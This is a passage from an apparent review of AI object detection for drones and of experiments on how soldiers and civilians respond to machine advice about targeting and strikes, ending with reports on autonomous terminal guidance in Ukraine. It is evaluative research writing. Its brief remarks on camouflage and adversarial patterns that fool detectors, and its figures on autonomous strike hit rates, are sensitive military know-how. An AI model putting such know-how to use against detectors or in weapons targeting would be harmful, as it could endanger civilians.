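As conditions worsened, the detectors missed more people, but most of the boxes they still drew were on people. An operator looking at a dark frame with no boxes can't tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has stopped working. The reviewer in the previous section, who checked every alert, wouldn't catch these misses because they produce no alert. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring the light during the flight and not relying on the detector when the light is too low, which would be easy to do. Glare off water was the only condition that also added many false alarms.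 At its strongest, it raised one detector's false detections on SARD from 33 to 655.

Opponents can also deliberately make objects hard to recognize. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. It scored 86.6 mAP on other uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multi-spectral covers, although the test with covers included only four types of vehicle. Training on images with artificial camouflage raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

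These were close-up photographs from ground level, in which a person could usually still see the vehicle clearly. The detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another. Since the types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, it could mistake one side's tank for the other's. From a drone's height, camouflage might also keep the detector from finding the vehicle at all, but this test could not measure that.

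The evidence on adversarial patterns, which are markings designed to fool a detector, is weaker. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, write that such patterns can hide a tank from a detector or make it pass for a civilian vehicle, but give no measurements. A test of decoys would have to count how often the detector mistakes a dummy for a real vehicle, while a test of camouflage counts the real vehicles it misses.

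### Whether confidence scores stay calibrated

Lehmann and colleagues found that models that classify aerial scenes became overconfident when the images were cloudy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors in new settings, notes that detectors can become either overconfident or underconfident, and that this may vary with the type of object, its size and its place in the scene. If so, applying the same correction to all confidence scores would improve some and worsen others.

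Zhang and Su tested how the contrast of a thermal image affects a detector's confidence that it has found a person. They cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them, pixels unchanged, into high-contrast ones. The detector's confidence was about 0.15 higher on average than when they pasted the people into other low-contrast images. When they moved people from high-contrast to low-contrast images, confidence fell by about 0.11. The samples were small, with 44 and 36 pasted people, but both shifts were statistically significant. The detector's confidence therefore depends partly on the background around a person. In the third of the images with the lowest contrast, 78.6% of detections were false, many of them with low confidence.

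They also found that a common way to train for calibration can make it worse. The method trains the model to treat any box with an IoU below 0.5 as wrong. For tiny people, as the formula above implies, this lowers the confidence of many well-placed boxes. In low-contrast images, the average calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. Defining a correct box by distance gave a lower error than the IoU rule. All these errors are fairly small, but Zhang and Su appear to have used the published split of HIT-UAV, in which test frames come from the same recordings as training frames. Errors would probably be larger at a new site.

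The mix of examples in a test can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) concerns the detection of incoming drones and uses a benchmark in which most frames contain a drone. On such a benchmark, a model that is confident and usually right will look well calibrated, regardless of how it would perform on frames without drones.

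Good calibration would not restore the lost detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the confidence scores match the model's actual accuracy more closely, but the fog still made the placement of the bounding boxes less accurate.

### Models that describe the scene

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary language. A detector can only draw a box labelled "person", but a vision-language model might report that two men are unloading a truck. In *Drone-PUR*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on about 18,400 multiple-choice questions about drone images. Some questions used a single picture, and others used a sequence, two viewing angles, or a colour image paired with a thermal one. The best model, Gemini-3.5-flash, answered 66.1% correctly, compared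 with 26.4% expected from guessing. Four people with a zoom tool scored between 92% and 99.7% on each of the nine tasks they took.

Scores varied widely by type of question. The best scores were 94% for naming an object and its features, but 39% for counting objects. On spatial questions, such as which way a pedestrian is facing or a vehicle is turning, no general-purpose model scored above 36%, compared with 25% for guessing and 96% for people. Yet Gemini-3.5-flash scored 76% on questions about why something had happened and 79% on what was going on. A model could therefore give a sensible account of a man approaching a checkpoint when he is walking away from it. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) cites similar evidence from aerial monitoring, where models made overconfident errors and gave interpretations that the images did not support.

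These scores probably understate what such models can do with ordinary footage, because Wu and colleagues removed questions that most of a group of eight small models could answer. The leading companies have also since released stronger models than those tested. Training on drone images raised the score of an open model with eight billion parameters from 52.7% to 70.3%, above Gemini-3.5-flash. Its counting score rose from 31% to 60% and its spatial score from 36% to 51%, but it still trailed Gemini on questions that required pure reasoning. The test and training images came from different videos in the same collection, so the gain on a new camera or in a new country could be smaller.

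### Vasankari's case that data is the main limit

Lauri Vasankari, a former naval officer, offers a general explanation for failures like these in *War Machine Learning* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku. Vasankari argues that the main constraint on military machine learning is the "data ecosystem", meaning the data plus the equipment and people needed to collect, label and correct it.

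The argument in Vasankari's dissertation draws on six publications. One tested image recognition in coastal waters using sonar, which makes pictures from sound echoes. The model failed because the sensor data was poor. More labelled images of the same quality would not obviously have helped, so the remedy has to start with the sensor and how people use it. Other studies concern reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, usually inside a simulator. Skills learned in simulation transferred poorly because realistic simulators and data from real operations were scarce. Vasankari also found that armed forces depend on commercial generative models that don't fit their needs. The dissertation proposes that they build their own through federated learning, which lets several organizations train a shared model without handing over their raw data.

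Much of the evidence from drones supports this view. Eker's team doubled the same detector's score on the hardest set by adding images from that setting. The Ukrainian models trained on roadside cameras were much less useful on aerial footage. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) also concludes that the choice of training data affected performance more than the model's design or size, and even the best combinations missed over 40% of targets. Secrecy makes the shortage of suitable data worse. According to *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), researchers who classify military aircraft by their movements typically use simulated flights because they can't get real combat data.

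But the algorithm can also matter a great deal. On the same thermal images, YOLO11n found 54.5% of people, while Venkat and Anjali's own much smaller network found 10.4%. In the landmine tests, all the detectors trained on the same Italian photographs, yet they scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 in the United States, depending on their design. RF-DETR's advantage may itself come from data, since one of its components had already learned from a large general collection of images. Vasankari's thesis seems strongest when the alternatives are all competent modern detectors, which is usually the choice a buyer faces. Neither better algorithms nor more training images will help much where the camera has recorded almost no light.

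### Status, intent and the missing "cannot tell"

A test can only score a model against answers that somebody wrote down in advance. A detector could in principle label a man in a field "person with weapon" every time and score perfectly without determining his legal status. Two men who look identical in an image can have different rights under the law of armed conflict, for instance if one of them is trying to surrender.

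Some researchers claim to test predictions of intent. In the work on aircraft movements, the researchers train and test their intent predictor on flight paths they generated themselves. A high score means that the model recovered the intent the simulation had assigned to each path. A real pilot may be lost, bluffing or undecided, and no one records the pilot's intent afterwards in a form a model could learn from.

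Good test design also removes many ambiguous cases. Eker's team masked out parts of images that they could not label reliably. When reviewers disagreed about a question, Wu and colleagues kept it only if every member of a panel agreed that the image supported the answer. This is reasonable, because a question without an agreed answer can't be marked. But it means a model can score well without being tested on images that competent people disagree about, which crews on ambiguous missions see all the time. Test designers could put some of these images back, make "cannot tell" the correct answer and mark a confident guess as an error.

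## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

The tests in the previous section scored models without anyone acting on their output. Psychologists and political scientists run experiments in which they set the quality of a machine's advice and measure how people respond to it.

Usually the participant answers a question, sees the machine's answer and then gives a final answer. The experimenter counts how often people follow wrong advice, which can be a sign of automation bias, and how often they reject right advice, which can be a sign of algorithm aversion. These counts alone don't prove either bias, because following wrong advice can be reasonable. Someone who can barely tell what the right answer is, and whose machine has a good record, should follow the machine even though it will sometimes be wrong.

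Probability theory gives a standard to compare people with. Take a question with two possible answers, a person who is right with probability p and a machine that is right with probability q. If their errors are independent, then whenever they disagree:

odds that the person is right = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

A person who is right 70% of the time and disagrees with a machine that is right 90% of the time has only a 21% chance of being right, and should normally switch to the machine's answer. If the machine is right half the time, the person still has a 70% chance of being right, and switching is a mistake. People can apply this rule only if they have some idea of how accurate the machine is, and in several of the experiments they had almost none.

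### A simulated drone strike with random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an ambiguous drone mission. The researchers told participants that a self-piloting drone would visit 12 places, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. At each place, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

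A robot then gave its opinion. The participant identified the target again, gave a new confidence rating and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants did not learn during the task whether their choices were right. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not avoid harm by always withdrawing.

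The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes. It actually processed no images and disagreed with the participant on half the trials, whether or not the participant was right, so its answers were no more accurate than chance.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-size humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. Their first identifications were right on 72.1% of trials. When the robot contradicted them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and accuracy on those trials fell to 53.8%. In 61.9% of the same trials, their decision to fire or withdraw went against their first identification. When the robot agreed with them, they kept their identification 98.8% of the time.

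The students were not simply obeying. If they had reversed 58.3% of their answers without regard to which were right, their final accuracy would have been about 46%:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.463

The first product is the share of right answers they would have kept, and the second is the share of wrong answers they would have corrected. Their actual accuracy was more than seven points higher than the sum of the two. If their first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the others, they reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. They were also more confident in the answers they kept despite the robot, with an average rating of 66, than in those they gave up, which averaged 49. So they had some sense of which memories were unreliable, but they would have been far more accurate if they had ignored the robot. Over all 12 trials the loss was about nine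 points rather than 18, because the robot agreed with them on the other half of the trials and almost nobody changed an answer there.

The second experiment gave 423 American adults the same task online, with less reassuring results. They reversed 67.3% of the identifications that the robot contradicted, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Reversing answers at the same rate but at random would have left accuracy at about 45%, so by this measure participants showed no ability to tell which answers to reverse. Yet Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model indicates that these participants, too, were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. Both results can hold only if first answers happened to be right about 75% of the time or more on the trials where the robot disagreed, well above the overall rate.

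The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, the projected robot had as much influence as the one in the room. In the second, participants reversed 67.9% of the answers that the machine contradicted when it was an animated humanoid, 68.9% when it talked but had no human shape, and 65.1% when it showed its verdicts in a text box. A plain label on an operator's screen might have nearly as much influence as a talking robot, although the text-box machine had first explained the task aloud.

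Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is accurate given the robot's real performance, but the participants had no way to discover how accurate the robot was. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. By the formula above, someone who believes that should switch whenever the two disagree, so the participants mostly reasoned soundly from a mistaken belief. The experiment therefore mainly measured how much competence people assume in an unfamiliar machine when they get no feedback on its accuracy. Drone crews who seldom learn whom a strike killed are in a similar position.

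When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, even though its agreement carried no information. A commander told that the operator and the software agree may therefore be dealing with an operator who is more confident but no more likely to be right.

In both experiments, people who first saw allies were less willing to change their minds than people who first saw enemies, so the robot's advice was less effective at persuading people to strike than at persuading them not to.

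There was no human adviser for comparison, so these participants might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. Remembering a symbol is also not much like studying drone video. Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes, not to reproduce how armed forces identify targets.

### Identifying aircraft, with advice from an algorithm or an analyst

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice described as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then identified ten more, with part of each aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.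 After most answers, a "team member" offered an identification. This adviser, whether algorithm or human, was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers also randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong regardless of how they described the adviser.

People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. Extensively tested advisers persuaded them more often than advisers still in testing. The human analyst was slightly more persuasive than the algorithm when both had been extensively tested, but the algorithm was more persuasive when both were still in testing.

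Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. In the study's best-known result, people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm, with other factors held constant. The chance rose to 25% at moderate levels and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as mild aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

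The curve counts all changed answers, including improvements, so it doesn't measure error directly. Its upper end is also based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. A separate comparison supports the interpretation more directly. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

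#### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. The rates were 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, though the ratio between the groups is similar. To look for errors, the researchers then examined only the easier rounds, in which the visible features determined the answer, and only advice from the algorithm. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%.

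Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. By both measures, the algorithm misled cadets less than half as often as the public.

Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which is not a significant difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion looks doubtful. Only about half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials means rejecting roughly 90% of it, which is hard to believe.

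A likelier explanation is that the count includes trials in which the participant was already right and the algorithm agreed, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, and their table has 1,592 of them. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and an algorithm's advice in four of nine conditions, would produce only about 1,560 trials in total and about 780 contradictions. If agreements are in the count, the 45% is very weak evidence about aversion. The finding about wrong advice would still hold, because a person can switch to a wrong answer only after giving a right one.

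The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They receive instruction in AI and in military decisions, and they were more sceptical than the public about whether AI is more accurate than people. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in untimed practice. The public managed 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice. The adjusted model allows for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also came from one country, took the survey three years later and were 72% male, against 43% of the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

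Whether advice came from the algorithm or the analyst made little difference in either group. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice from the algorithm and 6.1% after advice from the analyst. The public changed 12.1% and 11.1%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of the apparent deference to machines in these experiments may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

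### Soldiers and officer cadets who resisted the machine

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found that military personnel were averse to machine advice, although many legal scholars had expected the opposite. They built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the work as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

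Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The difference was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). In the second experiment, more detailed information about the target removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

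This is strong evidence about whom soldiers prefer to take a target from, but weaker evidence about whether they relied on the machine too much, because the experiment compared how often they approved strikes recommended by two sources. For example, a soldier who approved 60% of the machine's bad recommendations and 70% of the analyst's would prefer the analyst but still approve far too many of both. Similarly, refusing more of the machine's recommendations is algorithm aversion only if the machine was at least as reliable as the officers. If the participants suspected that it was worse, their caution was reasonable.

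Approval was also higher among soldiers who were male, politically conservative or vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's notes on the paper's tables, posted under Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Another reader found the result hard to reconcile with press reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in about 20 seconds. People who know researchers are watching may take more care, and a survey can't reproduce the pressure of a real campaign.

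*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues published by the Australian Army's research centre, found no effect in either direction. It tested 81 officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon covering a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which volunteers acted out encounters. One series showed a person coming out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and the other showed a man or woman walking past with a gun or a phone. The cadets were allowed to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

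Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the cadets' chance of deciding correctly, whether the footage was higher or lower resolution. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw themselves. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. That warning can't be the whole explanation, because people followed the advice of Holbrook's robot even though it also told them it was fallible.

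The researchers describe the right decision in their scenes as fairly obvious, but their results table suggests that the cadets often missed it. If the estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the cabin clips the cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle and about 29% of the time when the person held a camera. In the lower-resolution footage, the figures are about 82% and 14%. By these estimates, the cadets usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these errors, but the study found no significant benefit from them.

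The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though, because it had 81 people and split the results four ways. The largest estimate for labelling came from the lower-resolution cabin clips. It implies that cadets did worst with no labels and best with wrong ones, which makes little sense as a real effect and is probably noise.

### Misses and false alarms

The experiments described so far gave people advice on every case or nearly every case. Many drone systems instead raise an alarm when they detect something and otherwise stay silent. An operator then has to learn the habits of compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (carrying on when it doesn't). Dixon and Wickens designed two earlier experiments around this distinction, in which people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched the aircraft's gauges.

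Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision warning aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. Earlier work had found that the two errors affect people differently, but false alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, and this alone could have explained the difference. So Jackson and colleagues made the errors equally noticeable.

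People still obeyed alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. Their ratings of trust in the two aids fell by similar amounts, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that they used the aids quite differently.

This behaviour is broadly sensible. It is reasonable to respond quickly to an aid that rarely gives false alarms, and to trust the silence of one that gives many, because it has probably not missed much. The behaviour becomes dangerous when a crew takes it too far or when conditions change. In the rescue search described earlier, every alert was worth checking even though fewer than 2% were right. Rescuers who have checked 40 alerts and found only rocks may stop before they reach the hiker. A crew used to a detector that flags every bush would also be inclined to assume that silence means there is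 nothing to find, even when the detector has gone quiet only because the light is poor.

Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people supervised two drones at once. One was perfectly reliable, and the other was reliable 60% or 90% of the time. When the other drone was only 60% reliable, people trusted the perfect drone less and used it less. If this holds in the field, adding an unreliable detector to a good fleet could reduce the benefit a crew gets from the detectors it already has.

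### Explanations, procedures and training

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky's second experiment is the main evidence here that explanations change military decisions. According to the table notes, each strike scenario came with three items of source data. When soldiers saw these, they no longer favoured the human officers' recommendations, and the researchers report that the soldiers evaluated the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

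That would be an improvement if the machine's recommendations were as good as the officers', but if they were worse, the explanation would have removed a useful suspicion. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to show explanations with both right and wrong recommendations and check whether people got better at telling them apart. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make users check the output for themselves. They also report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

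Work on ships suggests that people also judge advice by whether it fits the rules they know. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an aid called Caskade, which recommends how to steer clear of an oncoming vessel. In an earlier experiment, people did better when they followed the aid, but they often rejected its advice to turn left in front of the other ship because their instructions were to turn right and pass behind. In two new experiments, the researchers built a general preference for turning right into the aid's algorithm and told users about it, and compliance rose substantially. Because the advice and the explanation changed together, the experiments don't show how much the explanation contributed. Drone software may need to give a reason when its recommendation departs from a crew's standard procedure, since the crew is likely to reject such advice even when it is right.

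Holbrook and colleagues propose measures that force people to think before they see advice, such as a compulsory pause or advice that appears only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Their own results give some reason to doubt this approach, because every participant had to commit to an answer and rate it before the robot gave its own, and most still changed their answer when the robot's was different. Recording the first answer would at least let a supervisor see later how often the software had changed someone's mind, which a log of final approvals does not show.

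The only evidence on training is the cadets' lower error rate and the curve in the nine-country survey, and neither comes from assigning people to training at random. The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6% after advice from one described as still in testing, while the young adults in the comparison group made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of justified confidence. An instructor would want officers to respond this way if the statement about testing were informative, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other. An army that teaches its officers to trust tested systems has to make sure that the tests resemble the mission, because a detector can do badly on a new hillside, as the previous section described.

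Training an individual may also achieve little if the organization encourages too much trust in the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats organizations as a source of automation bias alongside users and technical design. It gives the example of standing orders that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such an order may not be personally biased. None of these experiments included a chain of command, so they could not measure the effect of such orders.

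### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the same people can both accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. A study that reported only one of these errors would make them look either too trusting or too distrustful. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. With advice from a simulated recognition system that was right more than 90.5% of the time, people were more accurate than on their own. But they were never as accurate as the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and let some of its mistakes stand.

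The rest of the disagreement has several possible causes, because the main studies differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Participants | What people decided | What they had to go on | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 US adults | Whether to change their own identification, then whether to fire | Memory of a symbol seen for 0.65 seconds | None | Reversed 58% and 67% of contradicted answers |
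| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Whether to change their own identification | Partly hidden aircraft, 7–10 seconds | In practice only | Changed 23% of answers after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets; 702 young adults | Same | Same | In practice only | Followed wrong advice in 3.9% and 9.0% of easier trials |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | A recommendation, with or without source details | No right answer to report | Approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them |
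| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | Whether to shoot | Video of the person, about 20 seconds | None reported | Labels made no significant difference |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Holbrook's 58% covers only answers that the robot contradicted, while Horowitz and Kahn's 23% covers all advised answers, and their adviser agreed with about half of those. Among contradicted answers alone, their rate could be as high as 46%. That is much closer to Holbrook's result, especially as Horowitz and Kahn's participants had seen in practice how well they could do the task.

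The contrast with the Israeli study is probably due in good part to what the researchers measured. Changing one's mind about a symbol or an aircraft is a judgement of fact. Approving a strike also depends on how many civilians may die, who will be held responsible and whether the soldier wants the strike at all, so a soldier can fully believe the machine's identification and still refuse. Holbrook's participants did make a strike decision, but it followed directly from their identification, and they had no estimate of civilian deaths to weigh against it.

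The participants differ too. The studies that found the least deference to the machine used soldiers or officer cadets, and those that found the most used students and the public. This difference could come from the tasks rather than from military people being harder to mislead, because no soldiers have done Holbrook's memory task and no civilians have done Dobos's gunner task. Only Kahn and colleagues gave military and civilian participants the same task, and the cadets in that study were also far more skilled at it.

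Feedback probably matters because people can't adjust to a machine's accuracy if they never see it. Holbrook's participants went through all 12 trials without learning that the robot was useless. Horowitz and Kahn's participants knew their own practice scores, and those who got every practice picture right changed 18% of their answers after advice from an algorithm, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. However, none of these studies gave participants feedback on the machine's accuracy during the task, so the results can't show how quickly it would have helped.

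Ambiguity may explain why people deferred to the machine more in some experiments than in others, and it is the explanation that best fits drone missions. People deferred most when the evidence had vanished from the screen, less when they could see most of an aircraft, and not to any measurable degree when they could watch the person on video. Within Holbrook's experiments, too, the people who deferred were those who had been least sure. No single study has tested whether ambiguity is the deciding factor.

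Partial tests give only weak support to the idea that people rely more on machine advice when a judgment is harder. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points with an algorithm and 4.1 with a human analyst. The effect was small and not specific to machines, and because the harder rounds always came last, tiredness or practice could have contributed. Dobos and colleagues found no significant effect of labels even in their lower-resolution footage. The Israeli result was the opposite, since soldiers resisted the machine most when they had the least information about the target.

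These findings may be compatible if people in doubt tend to choose whichever option seems less terrible. They would then accept a machine's advice to hold fire more readily than its advice to attack. Holbrook's participants behaved a little like this, and so did the Israeli soldiers when collateral damage was high. This explanation is also untested, and it wouldn't help when holding fire is itself likely to get people killed.

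A proper test would give the same crews the same software, with a known error rate, and degrade the video step by step from clear to unreadable. Some crews would only identify what they saw, while others would decide whether to strike, and half of each group would get the same advice from a person. Including rescue crews would show whether people treat a doubtful alert differently when following it can save a life. As in tests of models, some scenes should be impossible to resolve, and crews should be able to answer "cannot tell". Participants in all the experiments in the table had to choose between two answers, whereas a real crew can often wait or send the drone round again.

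## Reports on AI-assisted drones and targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

A drone crew can send the aircraft back for a second look only while its radio link works. In Ukraine, both armies try to break that link by jamming, or broadcasting noise on the frequencies the other side's drones use. Jamming is the usual explanation for why software now makes decisions that pilots used to make. Most figures on how well the software makes them come from ministries, manufacturers and soldiers, who have reasons to favour one result.

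### Why jamming pushes decisions on board

The pilot of a first-person-view drone, a small, cheap type that both sides use for attacks, watches its camera picture and steers by radio. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has a great advantage over a distant pilot. Suppose the pilot is 8 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 100 metres from it. In open air, the noise reaches the drone 6,400 times as strong as the pilot's commands:

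(8,000 / 100)² = 6,400

Radios that hop between frequencies can resist some jamming. But the link tends to be worst just before impact, when trees or a ridge may also block the signal as the drone descends.

Once a drone loses its link to the pilot, it can do only what its software allows. A simple drone hovers, lands or crashes. A drone with a learned model on board can keep flying towards an object the model recognizes, but the pilot can't call it back if what looked like a truck turns out to be an ambulance.

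Another way to avoid jamming is to fly a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the commands and gives off no signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Their pilots can change their minds about a strike until the last moment. The cable has a fixed length and can snag, so it doesn't suit every flight, but jamming clearly doesn't force an army to leave the final decision to software.

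Armies also want autonomy to protect drone operators and shorten training. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, describes a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to take operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

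### Terminal guidance and its hit rates

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. A pilot flew a drone by hand and targeted a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on combat footage to recognize vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The test drone carried no explosive, but dozens of Ukrainian units already use this drone model in the war.

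This is terminal guidance, since a person chose the car. The head of the company's test team told NPR that people always select the target, but the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said this kind of software can also choose a target by itself. As with Anduril's Altius, the person's role seems to depend mostly on how people set up and use the drone.

*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots in Ukraine still flew drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes a more autonomous drone, the Bumblebee from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can work with or without a pilot under jamming. The same article says a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had chosen its own target, according to an analysis of the wreckage. *Без оператора і без зв’язку*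 (Шподарева, 2026) relays a developer's account of a Ukrainian trial of autonomous targeting about two years earlier.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a late-2024 Reuters story published by The Christian Science Monitor, also reports a large improvement in early tests, although only a small part of the fleet had the software.

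The CSIS figures are somewhat inconsistent. If a share p of drones succeed, an army needs 1/p drones per success on average, so eight or nine drones per target implies a success rate of 11–13%. CSIS also describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but that is true only if the original rate was near 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed were probably giving rough impressions from different units, and the manufacturers had products to sell.

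It is also unclear which drones the percentages cover. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 before they can lock on to anything, and hits the target with 45 of the other 60. The manufacturer can truthfully report a 75% hit rate, and the commander a 45% hit rate. CSIS adds that "success" can mean landing within a reasonable radius rather than on a particular point. There is no proper comparison group either. Commanders may have given the new drones to their best crews or used them against easier targets, and either choice would make the software look better than it is.

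The mechanism is plausible enough that some improvement is probably real. Ukraine's government has also begun to test it. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a September 2026 trial of seven companies' products. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

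A product that hits with probability p passes this test with probability:

3p² − 2p³

If all seven products hit 75% of the time, about six should pass, so the result fits the figures CSIS collected. But if they all hit only 60% of the time, six or more would still pass in nearly a quarter of such trials, and a product that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing. The trial was a reasonable check that the steering works, and the ministry used it to recommend products for purchase. But the ministry's account doesn't mention any jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles, so the trial didn't test whether the drone or its pilot could tell one vehicle from another.

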